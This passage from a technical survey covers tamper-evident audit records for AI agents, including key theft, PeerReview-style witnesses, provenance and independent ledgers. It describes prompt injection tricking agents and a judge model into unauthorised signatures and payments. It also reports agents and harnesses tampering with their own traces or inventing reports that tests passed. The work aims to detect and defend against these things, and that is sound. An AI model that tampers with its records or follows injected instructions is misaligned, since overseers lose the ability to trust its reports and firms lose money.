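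A signing device can also log its requests. If the record contains a signature with no matching request in the device's log, either someone copied the key or the log is incomplete. The device's log therefore needs its own protection. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype writes its signing requests to an ordinary log with no hash chain or signatures. They say a real deployment should add them.

Timestamps help if someone other than the key's holder records them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls should sign receipts for those calls and publish them in a public log. A thief with a service's key can backdate a receipt, so once a key has been revoked (publicly declared untrustworthy), Figuera judges its receipts by when the log accepted them and ignores the dates written in them. Receipts logged before the theft remain valid, and verifiers reject any logged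 after the revocation. Between the theft and the revocation, both the thief and the real service can add receipts, and the log's timestamps don't show who signed which.

Designers disagree about what to do with that interval. In *Aegon*, receipts that the system has already verified stay valid after revocation. This protects honest users, but it also preserves anything a thief submitted in time to be verified. Itkis and Xie (2003), in *Generalized Key-Evolving Signature Schemes or How to Foil an Armed Adversary*, argue that recovery from a theft should, where possible, cancel the signatures made with the exposed key. For an audit trail, cancelling the signatures seems safer, at least when outsiders such as the bank can confirm the genuine entries again.

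The thief may also sign an entry with the same number as one of the real signer's. If the purchasing agent and the thief each sign a different entry 212, both signatures verify, and anyone who sees both entries knows that something is wrong, but not which entry is genuine or whether the firm wrote both. Comparing copies between several parties can help with this problem. A careful thief avoids duplicating a number by sending a signed order directly to the bank, outside the numbered log.

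Itkis (2003), in *Cryptographic Tamper Evidence*, builds this kind of collision into the signatures. A procedure called Div compares any two signatures and determines whether a forger made one of them, even if the forger has copied every secret in the system. It needs no logs or special hardware. The signer keeps changing its secrets using fresh random numbers, so after a theft they stop matching the thief's copy. Div may not show which of the two signatures is the forgery. It also needs a suitable pair to compare, so it can't help if the real agent stops signing once the thief has the key.

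Fail-stop signatures are meant to protect against a forger who breaks the mathematics behind them. *Proving a Forged Signature* (2020) lists their properties. Forging one should be very hard, but if someone does, the real signer can prove the forgery, and everyone stops using the scheme. The signer also can't make a signature and later pass it off as forged.

In one construction, the signer has four secret numbers a, b, c and d, and publishes g^a·h^b and g^c·h^d. Here g and h are public, and the signer does not know the number x for which h = g^x. The signature on a message m is the pair s = a + mc and t = b + md, and each key signs only one message. Many sets of four numbers fit the published values. Even a forger with unlimited computing power can't tell which set the signer holds, so the forged pair (s′, t′) will almost certainly differ from the pair the signer would have made. If both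 pairs pass the check for the same message, then g^s·h^t = g^s′·h^t′, and the signer can compute

x = (s − s′) / (t′ − t)

The scheme assumes that the signer could not have found x unaided, so publishing x proves that someone else made the forgery. This would be useful if an algorithm such as P-256 failed, but it doesn't help if the key is stolen. A thief who has all four numbers produces the same pair as the signer, so there is no difference from which to compute x.

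### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, documents the theft of a signing key in a case that did not involve AI agents. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, used the stolen key to read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

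The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A login token is a short signed statement that its holder may access an account. The group used the key to sign its own tokens, and the mail servers accepted the signatures as valid and gave the group access. Because of a separate flaw, the servers also accepted the consumer key for business and government accounts.

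The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using a different kind of record, a log of every access to its mailboxes. It had paid extra for the log and had written its own alert for unusual activity, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. Few other victims had bought it, and Microsoft could not supply past entries to customers who hadn't.

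Microsoft at first suspected infected devices or stolen passwords. Ten days after the State Department's report, it found that its identity system had not issued the intruders' tokens, and that the key used to sign them should have been retired in 2021. After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any further use had to be hostile. The intruders' attempts to use it helped Microsoft trace what they had done. A firm that suspects an agent's key has been stolen could likewise compare the signatures in circulation with the recorder's own list, then revoke the key and see who keeps using it.

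Nobody established how or when the key was stolen. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key at its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It then found no dump containing the key, told the Board in November that its account was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly in March 2024. According to the Board, Microsoft lacked the logs to determine when the group had taken the key. The start of the intrusion is also uncertain, because the published date of 15 May reflected a standard 30-day limit on keeping logs.

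The compromise could therefore have happened at any time between 2016 and May 2023. If the key had signed an audit trail, an auditor relying only on the signatures would have had to doubt up to seven years of entries. Forward-secure signing would have stopped someone who took the key in 2021 from forging signatures for 2020, but the auditor still wouldn't have known that the theft happened in 2021. Outside checkpoints would have made later changes to the early entries detectable, whenever the theft took place.

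### Does a valid signature show that the agent acted?

Non-repudiation means that a signer can't credibly deny what they signed. *InterSAGE* takes a valid signature to show that the named agent acted, provided the agent's certificate traces back to a central registry. Each step from the signature to that conclusion can fail separately.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The signature verifies with this public key | It doesn't, which anyone can check |
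| Nobody can make such a signature without the private key | Someone breaks the algorithm |
| The public key belongs to the purchasing agent, for this purpose | The registry lists the wrong key, or a verifier accepts a key meant for something else, as Microsoft's mail servers did |
| Only the agent's own signing component could use the private key at that time | Someone copied the key or took over the component |
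| The request to sign came from the agent | Another program used the agent's open session |
| The entry describes something that took place | The recorder wrote a false entry and had it signed |

*InterSAGE* supports the third step with its chain of certificates and the fourth with its protected kernel. Under the protocol, a claim that the kernel was compromised would be judged against records of how well the kernel protected the key and what software was running. Those records are useful evidence about theft but not about the fifth step, because even a sound kernel will sign a correctly formed request from the wrong program.

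Even if all six steps hold, the owner may not have wanted the action. Sambrook and Sovio treat this as the central problem of hardware keystores. Once a session is open, the device can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one caused by an injected instruction. In 144 trials with three models, injected text led to an unauthorised signature 18.1% of the time without extra protection, and never with all their checks in place. In the strictest check, the operator registers the hash of the approved document before the agent reads anything, and the system signs only a document with that hash. A signature made under this rule is better evidence because it also shows that the signed bytes are the ones the operator registered. For the purchasing agent, the firm could register each payment order once the manager has approved it.

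The strict check is impossible when the document doesn't exist beforehand, for example when the agent has to write the code it signs. In that situation, a second language model judged whether the signing request matched the user's instructions, using details such as the file name. When the researchers named the substitute file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge approved it in all 60 trials. In such cases the system relies on asking a person.

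Owners can also use theft as an excuse. A firm that regrets a payment might say that someone stole its key, or even leak the key on purpose to make the story believable. This is a good reason to hold owners to their signatures unless they have evidence of theft. An outside timestamp from before the alleged theft rules out the excuse for the entry it covers, and forward-secure signatures rule it out for entries signed in periods before the theft.

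Xing and colleagues propose a second signature to make denial harder. In their system, the user and the chatbot's server both sign a digest of the user's whole account, so neither can rewrite a conversation alone. If the bank countersigned the agent's payment orders in the same way, the firm could not invent an order or hide one that the bank had kept. But a thief with the agent's key could send the bank an order for 48,000 euros, and the bank would countersign it in good faith. The two signatures would prove that the bank received the order, but the firm would still have to find out who sent it.

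## How signed messages between agents expose a liar and protect the innocent

When two firms' agents trade, each can collect signed evidence of what the other sent and received. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) turned this idea into a general system for computers that don't trust each other. Each computer, or node, logs its messages, and other nodes check the log against the signatures they hold and the program the node should be running.

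PeerReview calls a node correct if it follows its program and faulty if it departs from it, whether because of broken hardware, an intruder or a dishonest owner. This differs from the earlier definition of a faulty agent, because an agent that obeys malicious instructions in an invoice may be following its program exactly, and would then count as correct.

### Receipts and witnesses

Suppose agent A buys for one firm and agent B sells for another. When A sends B an order, they go through these steps:

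1. A adds an entry to its own log, with a number, the type SEND, and the order and recipient as content. It computes the entry's hash: h(k) = H(h(k−1), number, type, H(content)).
2. A sends the order to B, along with the previous hash h(k−1), the entry's number, and a signature on that number and h(k).
3. B recomputes h(k) from the order it received and checks the signature. If the check fails, B discards the order.
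4. B logs the order as an entry of type RECV and returns an acknowledgement, which includes B's signature on the number and hash of that entry.

The signed number and hash make up a signed log head, which PeerReview calls an authenticator. It commits the signer to that entry and, through the chain, to every entry before it. After the exchange, A and B can each prove that the other logged the order. Neither can invent an incoming message, because a RECV entry needs a matching log head from the sender.

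Each node also has witnesses, other nodes that check its log. A and B pass the log heads they receive to each other's witnesses. This matters when a node equivocates, meaning it shows different versions of its log to different parties. For example, B might have 10 units in stock and promise 8 to A and 5 to another customer, C. Each promise looks fine by itself, and B can show A one log and C another.

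B's witnesses, however, receive log heads from both customers. A witness picks the heads with the lowest and highest numbers and asks B for every entry between them. If B has kept a single log, these entries form one chain that contains the hashes in all the other heads. If B has kept two logs, no such chain exists, and B's signatures prove that it kept more than one.

The witness then checks B's behaviour by starting a copy of B's program from a recent snapshot, feeding it the inputs in the log, and comparing its outputs with those B recorded. It also searches B's log for heads received from other nodes and sends them to those nodes' witnesses, in case B was hiding another node's misbehaviour.

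In one experiment, three faulty nodes in an email system tried to suppress a stored item. One user stored the item and left. When another user asked for it ten seconds later, the faulty nodes replied that it didn't exist. The witnesses exposed them after this first false reply, even though the two users were never online at the same time.

The checking adds network traffic and computation. With five witnesses per node, average traffic in the email system rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A file server with two witnesses handled about a third of its usual load, because each server also had to rerun the work of two others. Witnesses can put off this work until a quiet period, but then they detect faults later.

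### An order for 10 or for 100

A says it ordered 10 units. B has delivered 100 and shows an order for 100 with A's signature. Suppose the order is entry 57 in A's log and entry 83 in B's.

Anyone with A's public key can make the first check by recomputing the hash of entry 57 from B's copy of the order and seeing whether A's signature matches. If B changed the 10 to 100 after the order arrived, the signature won't match and B's document proves nothing. A also has B's signed acknowledgement, which commits B to a hash for entry 83. When the acknowledgement arrived, A checked that this hash matched an order for 10. If B shows its witnesses a log with 100 in entry 83, the hash will differ from the one B signed, which proves that B altered its log.

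If the signature is valid, someone signed an order for 100 with A's key. A's witnesses then ask for A's log up to entry 57. If A's log shows an order for 10 at that entry, A has signed two different hashes for the same entry number. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call this kind of evidence a "signed confession" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a 2006 forerunner of PeerReview. Any other node can check it without trusting B or the witnesses.

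If A's log also has 100, A did order 100 units. A witness then reruns A's program on the logged inputs to check whether A followed it. If the program orders 10, A departed from it, and the signed log proves it. If the program orders 100, A is correct in PeerReview's sense, and the mistake lies in the program or its inputs. A may also have sent two genuine orders, 10 in entry 57 and 100 in entry 60, in which case the rerun would show whether the program called for the second.

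A might instead deny sending anything. B then gives A's witnesses two log heads that A signed, one from before the order and one that covers it. Together they prove that A, if correct, must have the entries in between. If A produces those entries, they will include the order. If it produces different ones, they won't match its signatures. If it refuses to answer, every correct node will suspect it.

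If B denies receiving the order but A has B's acknowledgement, the denial is false, because B signed a commitment to having logged the order. Without an acknowledgement, A sends the order to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. B can then resend its earlier acknowledgement or, if it hadn't received the order before, accept and acknowledge it now. B falls under suspicion only if it does neither.

This procedure gets the order delivered, but doesn't establish whether the first copy arrived. If the price was valid only until noon and B acknowledges at 12:20, the firms can still argue about whether B ignored the first copy or the network lost it. An acknowledgement shows only that B logged the order, so A needs a separate signed acceptance to show that B agreed to sell.

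### Proof, suspicion and the two guarantees

A node exposes another when it has proof of a fault, and suspects it when the other has not answered a message or request. Proof is permanent, but suspicion ends as soon as the suspect answers, because a slow network can make an honest node look silent. Until then, the other nodes can stop dealing with the suspect. In a test with streamed audio and video, one node passed on its share only when witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the stream, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

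PeerReview makes two guarantees, which it calls completeness and accuracy. Here the words describe accusations against nodes, whereas earlier they described log entries.

Completeness has two parts. First, if a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it forever. Second, if a node breaks its protocol in a way that affects a correct node through a chain of messages, every correct node eventually exposes, or forever suspects, that node or one of its faulty accomplices. An accomplice is a node that sent messages as a result of the faulty node's message.

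Accuracy means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

Allowing for accomplices weakens the completeness guarantee. Suppose C sends B an improper request, B goes along with it, and A sees only B's later message, which looks normal. If B refuses to hand over its log, the others will suspect B forever, but they may never learn about C. According to the 2006 paper, a faulty node may never be detected. The guarantee is only that investigators will eventually find some faulty node, with no deadline, and their only evidence may be that node's silence.

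An extended version of the 2007 paper by Haeberlen and colleagues gives the formal definition. Every message m has a history H(m), the sender's log up to the moment of sending. The sender is detectably faulty if m affects a correct node and one of two things is true:

- the sender's program could not have produced H(m);
- the sender also sent a message m′ that affects a correct node, and neither H(m) nor H(m′) is a beginning of the other.

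The supplier that promised 13 units when it had only 10 meets the second condition, even if an honest program could have produced either of its two logs on its own.

The proof of accuracy shows why an honest node, A, can always answer an accusation. Someone who demands a stretch of A's log must present two log heads that A signed. Nobody else can forge these, so A has the entries and can supply them. Someone who complains that A ignored a message must present the message, which A can then acknowledge immediately. An accuser can prove that A kept two logs only by presenting two different hashes that A signed for the same entry number, and an honest node never uses a number twice. An accuser can prove that A departed from its program only if a rerun gives a different result, which can't happen to an honest node because the program is deterministic.

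### Assumptions that language-model agents break

Each step of that proof depends on an assumption, and so does detection.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals a signing key | An innocent agent can appear to have signed two histories | Often not, since many keys are in files that the agent's tools can read |
| Each node is correct or has at least one correct witness | Faults can go unnoticed, but correct nodes remain safe from exposure | It can, if the firm chooses independent witnesses |
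| The program is deterministic | A rerun can differ and expose an honest node | Usually not, because models normally choose their words partly at random |
| Faults show in messages to correct nodes | Nobody detects them | Only in part, since many services that agents use don't log or acknowledge messages this way |
| The program defines correct behaviour | Harmful behaviour can count as correct | Not for a model that follows hostile instructions |

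A stolen key is the greatest danger to an innocent agent. A thief with A's key could sign a second entry 57, this one for 100 units, creating a conflict like the earlier one between two entries numbered 212. The witnesses would then wrongly identify A as a liar.

The number of witnesses needed is often small. If a fraction φ of N nodes is faulty and each node has ψ randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is

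1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N

With 1,000 nodes, a tenth of them faulty, assigning nine witnesses to each node reduces the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses to about one in a million. The calculation assumes that faults are spread independently of who watches whom. If the witnesses were agents running on the same model, a single hostile text might mislead all of them. A witness doesn't need a language model to compare log heads, because an ordinary program can do it.

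The need for determinism caused trouble even for ordinary software. The researchers had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel because its file system chose storage locations at random. Their audits also flagged email nodes whose only problem was a timing bug that occurred in the original run or the rerun, but not both. This helped the developers find the bugs, but it also shows how an honest node can fail the test. PeerReview's usual remedy is to log the source of the variation, such as the time or the starting value of a random-number generator. This is harder with language models, as a later section explains.

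PeerReview lets a designer leave any component out of the part that witnesses check, so witnesses need not rerun the model. The harness would log the model's reply as an input, and the witness would rerun only the harness. If the model had named the supplier's real account and the harness had paid 7731, the rerun would expose the harness. A dishonest harness could still log a false reply, since no other node received the model's reply. PeerReview has the same problem when a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. Only another source, such as a nearby station, can show that the report is false. The provider's signature on the model's reply could show that a logged reply is false.

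Even a perfect rerun wouldn't help with prompt injection. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay 7731, a faithful copy of the model may follow it too, and the witness will find nothing wrong. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between the letter and the spirit of a protocol. In a storage system, for example, witnesses can expose users who contribute no space only if the protocol sets a minimum. The purchasing firm could likewise add a rule that the harness pays only accounts in the supplier's file. Witnesses could then prove that a payment to any other account was a fault.

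### When compromised machines lie about causes

PeerReview finds nodes that broke their protocol, but an investigator often starts from a symptom and wants to know what caused it. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for answering such questions. Provenance is a record of what each piece of data was derived from. An intruder may control some of the machines that supply this record, and can make them produce a false explanation or implicate another machine.

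Running an ordinary provenance system on top of PeerReview doesn't solve this, because an intruder can first corrupt the provenance records. PeerReview will detect the corruption but can't repair it, and the damage may have spread to records on other machines. The intruder can then carry out a second attack without breaking the protocol again, and the corrupted records will show no trace of it.

Zhou and colleagues therefore divide every explanation into small steps and make one node responsible for each. Suppose the purchasing firm uses two agents, a reader that extracts account numbers from invoices and a payer that sends the money. An investigator asks why the payer sent 48,000 euros to 7731. Traced backwards, the explanation would be:

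- the payer made the payment because it believed the reader had reported account 7731;
- the payer believed this because it had received a message with that number;
- the reader had sent the message;
- the reader had taken the number from its input.

The system colours legitimate steps black and provably faulty ones red. If the reader had no basis for reporting 7731, its sending step is red. The payer's belief and payment stay black because the payer acted properly on what it received. A step is yellow until the responsible node supplies its evidence. If it stays yellow, the node is refusing to respond and is therefore faulty.

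The colours have limits. If the reader lies about what the invoice contained, the step stays black because no other node can observe the reader's inputs, though a person with the original invoice could notice the lie. Lying would be harder if the supplier's own node had signed the invoice, because the reader can't forge another node's messages. Two compromised agents can exchange secret messages that never appear in the explanation, as long as they otherwise behave normally. If a node gives two inconsistent accounts, the system detects the inconsistency but accepts one of them arbitrarily.

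The guarantees resemble PeerReview's. No step on a correct node turns red, and with enough evidence from correct nodes, every node with a detectable fault has at least one red or yellow step. But an investigator may be unable to see past a yellow step, so a machine that doesn't respond can hide other faulty nodes. Zhou and colleagues suggest repairing that machine, verifying its earlier actions and then continuing the search.

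One feature suits language models particularly well. For a component whose workings nobody can inspect, the designer can write a "maybe" rule, which states what an output may be derived from without predicting whether it will appear. For the purchasing agent, such a rule might be:

payment(supplier, account, amount) ← maybe: invoice(supplier, amount) and file(supplier, account) and approval(supplier, amount)

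The model can still choose whether to pay. If it pays, the investigator can check, without rerunning the model, that an invoice, an entry in the supplier's file and an approval existed with matching details. The rule can't show which invoice the model relied on if several would fit, or whether the payment was a good idea.

The system also assumes that the investigator is allowed to see every step on every machine. That is reasonable within one firm, but a buyer and a seller would have to agree on what to reveal. A firm can also use "maybe" rules to hide a confidential calculation while still disclosing its inputs.

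### Conflicting votes

All these methods find the culprit after the harm. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough when the effects are serious and irreversible, such as when a cash machine pays out money. For such actions, several machines can use a consensus protocol to vote before anything happens. The protocol needs at least 3f + 1 machines to keep working correctly when up to f of them are faulty. According to the 2006 paper, detection alone needs only f + 1, because one correct machine is enough to find the evidence.

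Signed votes are also useful as evidence if the protocol fails. Suppose four machines approve payments, and each decision needs three signed votes. The protocol is safe if at most one machine is faulty. The bank then receives two conflicting decisions from the same round of voting, one to pay the supplier's real account and one to pay account 7731. Each decision has three valid signatures, which makes six signatures from four machines, so at least two machines must have signed both. An honest machine votes only once per round, so the two signatures from each of those machines prove that it is faulty.

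In general, two groups of 2f + 1 voters out of 3f + 1 share at least f + 1 members:

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

The calculation works no matter how many machines are faulty, as long as someone kept both sets of votes and nobody has stolen the machines' keys.

Votes from different rounds are harder to judge because an honest machine may change its vote after a round fails. Two different votes therefore don't prove misconduct by themselves. The investigator needs to know which earlier votes the machine had seen and whether the rules allowed it to switch. Some protocols require machines to sign that information, which can let the investigator prove who caused a failure. Without it, the investigator may only be able to list suspects.

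### Forked conversations with a chatbot

Many users have no group of witnesses, but their phone and laptop can do part of the witnesses' job in VCT, the system in which the user and the chatbot server both sign a digest of the user's account. Xing and colleagues designed VCT for records that don't form a single sequence, because users edit questions, ask for new answers and delete conversations.

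Each question and its answer form one entry, which also contains the hash of the entry before it. If the user asks for a new answer, the chain splits into two branches. A Merkle tree combines the last hashes of all branches into one root for the conversation, and a second tree combines the conversation roots into a root for the account. After each change, the server signs the new account root and sends it with proofs of what changed. The device checks the proofs against the last root it accepted, then signs the new root too.

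The firm could use the provider's signature on the root to detect a router that alters an agent's model replies, because the root depends on every reply. VCT wasn't built for this purpose, and the firm would need the provider's genuine public key to check the signature.

A dishonest server can show the phone one history and the laptop another. Each device sees a series of valid changes and signs them, so each history has both the server's signature and the device's. To detect this, the devices first synchronise with the server and pause the conversation, then exchange their latest roots over an encrypted channel. Different roots indicate a fork. The comparison took about 0.3 milliseconds in the prototype, whether the account held 5 conversations or 100, because the devices exchange only roots and signatures.

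A further check stops the server from hiding entries and delivering them later. Suppose the phone synchronises at 10:00 and receives a state that the user signed at 9:30. The server later delivers an entry from the laptop dated 9:45. That entry already existed at 10:00, so the server should have included it. The phone rejects the entry and treats it as evidence that the server withheld the latest state.

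VCT protects honest users better than honest servers. An outside auditor checking a claim of forking looks only for two different account roots, each with valid signatures from both sides. But the root changes after every exchange, so honest roots from Monday and Tuesday would pass this test, and a user could present them as a fork to frame the server. The devices avoid this problem by synchronising before they compare roots, but the auditor's check doesn't require proof that they did.

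PeerReview's stricter test would help here, because it treats two log heads as proof of a fork only if they conflict, and it lets the accused supply the entries that connect them. VCT's server already keeps the full series of account changes, so an auditor could ask it to show how Monday's root led to Tuesday's. An honest server could do so, but one that had forked the history could not.

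## Why a valid seal does not make a record true or complete, and what a second record adds

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints seal a log by protecting the entries that the recorder wrote, but they can't reveal an action that it never wrote down. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of the Agent Flight Recorder, which protects recorded events but doesn't ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

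*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an example from the firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the recorder may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To tell which happened, the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent the email. An auditor with only the signed log wouldn't know about the fourth email.

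### Two histories that leave the same log

The paper turns this example into a proof. It first requires the claim under audit to name its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Here the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had an approved grant. The rule takes the records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

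Now consider two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants. In the other, it also sends email c without a grant, and the recorder leaves c out. The log contains a and b either way, with the same hashes and signatures. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". In symbols, with L(w) for the log that history w leaves behind:

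L(w₁) = L(w₂), with the claim true in w₁ and false in w₂ ⇒ verdict(L) = undecidable

The same argument applies to any log that looks clean, because the recorder could have omitted a further violation. A rule based only on what the agent and its team wrote can therefore never support the claim that every email complied. Better signatures don't change this. A checkpoint held by an outsider doesn't either, because the outsider received a digest of only the submitted entries, which didn't include c.

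Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. One email without a grant, such as tx-23, is enough if the authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant period. Every history that fits the records then contains a violation, no matter how many other emails are missing from the agent's log.

| Records the auditor has | Can they support "every email had a grant"? | Can they refute it? |
|---|---|---|
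| The agent's signed log | No | No, because only the server's log can show that a grant was missing |
| The agent's signed log and a complete grant log | No | Yes, if the agent's log lists an email without a grant |
| An incomplete gateway log and a complete grant log | No | Yes, if the gateway shows that the agent sent an email without a grant |
| A complete gateway log and a complete grant log | Yes, if every email has a grant and none can bypass the gateway | Yes, on the same evidence as with an incomplete gateway log |

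Financial auditors can test completeness against a bank statement, but an agent's actions often have no such counterpart unless someone arranges for one.

### How far the premises hold

The proof assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record everything that passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records. It also assumes that the agent's team may omit actions but never records one that didn't happen.

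Real gateways fall short of this. They lose logs, as the authorisation server did for the hour of tx-31, and they may record only a shared account when the auditor needs to know who used it. If the gateway can miss an email, there is again a possible history in which neither log contains c, and strict support is impossible. How much this matters depends on why entries go missing. If the gateway and the agent's recorder each miss one email in 200, at random and independently, both will miss the same email once in 40,000. But someone hiding a violation removes it from the agent's log on purpose, so it goes undetected whenever the gateway misses it, or one time in 200.

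The definition of soundness is also very strict because it allows no wrong verdicts. Financial auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error, an approach the paper doesn't cover. With a reliable gateway, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the agent very probably complied. A larger sample from the agent's own log wouldn't give the same confidence, because an email omitted from the log can't appear in any sample of it.

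The assumption that nobody invents entries does not always hold. An intruder with the agent's key could add an entry for an email that nobody sent and make an honest firm appear to have broken its policy. The impossibility result still holds, because allowing invented entries only adds to the possible histories. The refutation, however, can no longer rely on the log entry alone to prove that the agent sent the email. The auditor also needs the gateway's record of the delivery, which they have for tx-23.

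Finally, the gateway and the authorisation server are independent only in that other teams run them, so a manager with authority over all three teams could have all three logs changed. A record at another company is harder for that manager to change. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations, in which the organisation that receives a request logs each action it allows, with the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. But if the two organisations later disagree about an order, the receiver has reasons to slant the record. Its log is strong evidence when it goes against the receiver's interests, but if it favours the receiver, the auditor should also ask for the sender's signature on the message, as PeerReview does.

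### What harnesses record about themselves

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check against something the harness hadn't written. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation. The other two, aider and deepseek-harness, only appended to their records, and deepseek-harness also computed a checksum over its record.

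A language model scored each framework three times, and a model from another company got the same result. People re-checked some of the study's other scores but not these. The sample leaves out Claude Code, whose source the researchers couldn't inspect in the same way. The finding covers only what the frameworks supply, since a firm can add its own outside logging.

The researchers call a record of this kind hearsay because the harness is its only source. They tested whether a hash chain would expose a false record by making a harness falsify its record in 28 runs. The harness left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The harness's own chain verified in all 28 runs because it covers whatever the harness writes.

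The agent itself may also have access to the file. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that agents with write access to their own traces altered them in tests.

Records can mislead even when nobody has falsified them. In the 28 SWE-agent runs from the earlier example, the model made 412 tool calls, and the saved records omitted 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two. SWE-agent sent each refusal back to the model, and it could affect what the model did next, but the saved records don't show these refusals. Of 395 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 had missing or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader, and SWE-agent wrote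 31 of those 33.

### How well readers notice a false record

Dai and colleagues then gave three language models, acting as examiners, records from 140 coding runs, made up of two attempts at each of 14 tasks with each of five harnesses. The examiners had to name the fault in the code, say whether the agent had fixed it, and cite evidence. For a separate test, the researchers altered copies of 115 records by leaving out, changing or inventing an entry. The examiners read altered and clean copies one at a time and said whether anyone had tampered with them. Human volunteers read 14 of the runs for the first test and judged the altered and clean copies of all 115 records for the second.

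| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The examiners were good at diagnosis. With only the final code, they named the fault in at most 17% of the runs they answered, so the records clearly helped. But the most useful detector, Claude Sonnet 5, noticed only about half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more of them, along with many clean records. Both models flagged altered records at a rate 43.5 percentage points higher than clean ones, which suggests that Gemini was mainly more inclined to suspect tampering.

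Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong if tampering is rare. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, Claude would flag about 49 of them and 515 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A flag is more likely to be right when an investigator already has reason to suspect that record.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude whether the records from the false-writing runs were faithful, it objected to all 14 that contained the invented paragraph, perhaps because the paragraph mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere. It objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest records, which isn't much of a difference. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers had earlier asked only what happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own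 report all 14 times.

The examiners also overrated their evidence. They described 87% to 96% of their citations as corroborated, meaning that the citation rested on more than the agent's own account. Under the researchers' mechanical rule, only 41% to 69% were corroborated, even though the rule counted tool output that the harness itself had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of citations pointed to material that the harness hadn't written. An examiner can therefore give a correct and well-cited explanation of a fault without having checked the record.

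### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an independent record, which they call a ledger, kept by a process outside the harness. Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings by running programs or changing files, and the ledger covers both. A proxy (a relay that all traffic to and from the model must pass through) logs each request and reply. The computer's operating system supplies a log of each process started, its exit code and each file changed. The process that keeps the ledger chains its rows together and has a public service timestamp the latest one. It also copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so that later edits to the file show up.

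A program then splits both accounts into units, such as one reply or one tool result, and compares them. With R for the units in the harness's record and L for those in the ledger:

omitted = L \ R (in the ledger but not the record)

added = R \ L (in the record but not the ledger)

If the harness changes an order to pay the account ending 7731 into an order to pay the supplier's real account, the search for additions finds the real account number and the search for omissions finds 7731. The search for omissions can miss such a change if the record holds a second copy of the original text, so the search for additions is more reliable for detecting changes.

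Each record format needs a short rule, 15 to 26 lines of code, for finding the units. Three of the five formats also need exemptions for text that a harness may properly write but that never passes through the proxy. For example, when a run ends, the harness may save the last tool's output without sending it back to the model. The comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether a passage sounds plausible. Simply giving the examiners the ledger achieved much less, changing how often they named the fault by about two points at most, and much of what they cited from it was the agent's own words.

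| Test | Altered records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 false-writing runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 of 115 with only those named beforehand |
| New model, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same fixed rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test on held-out records resembles an auditor's situation, because the program read each record alone and the researchers hadn't used these records to write the rules for finding units. The program found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 inventions. The low false-alarm figure is less convincing, since the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing these records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program flagged almost a third of the clean records,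 mostly because of final tool outputs.

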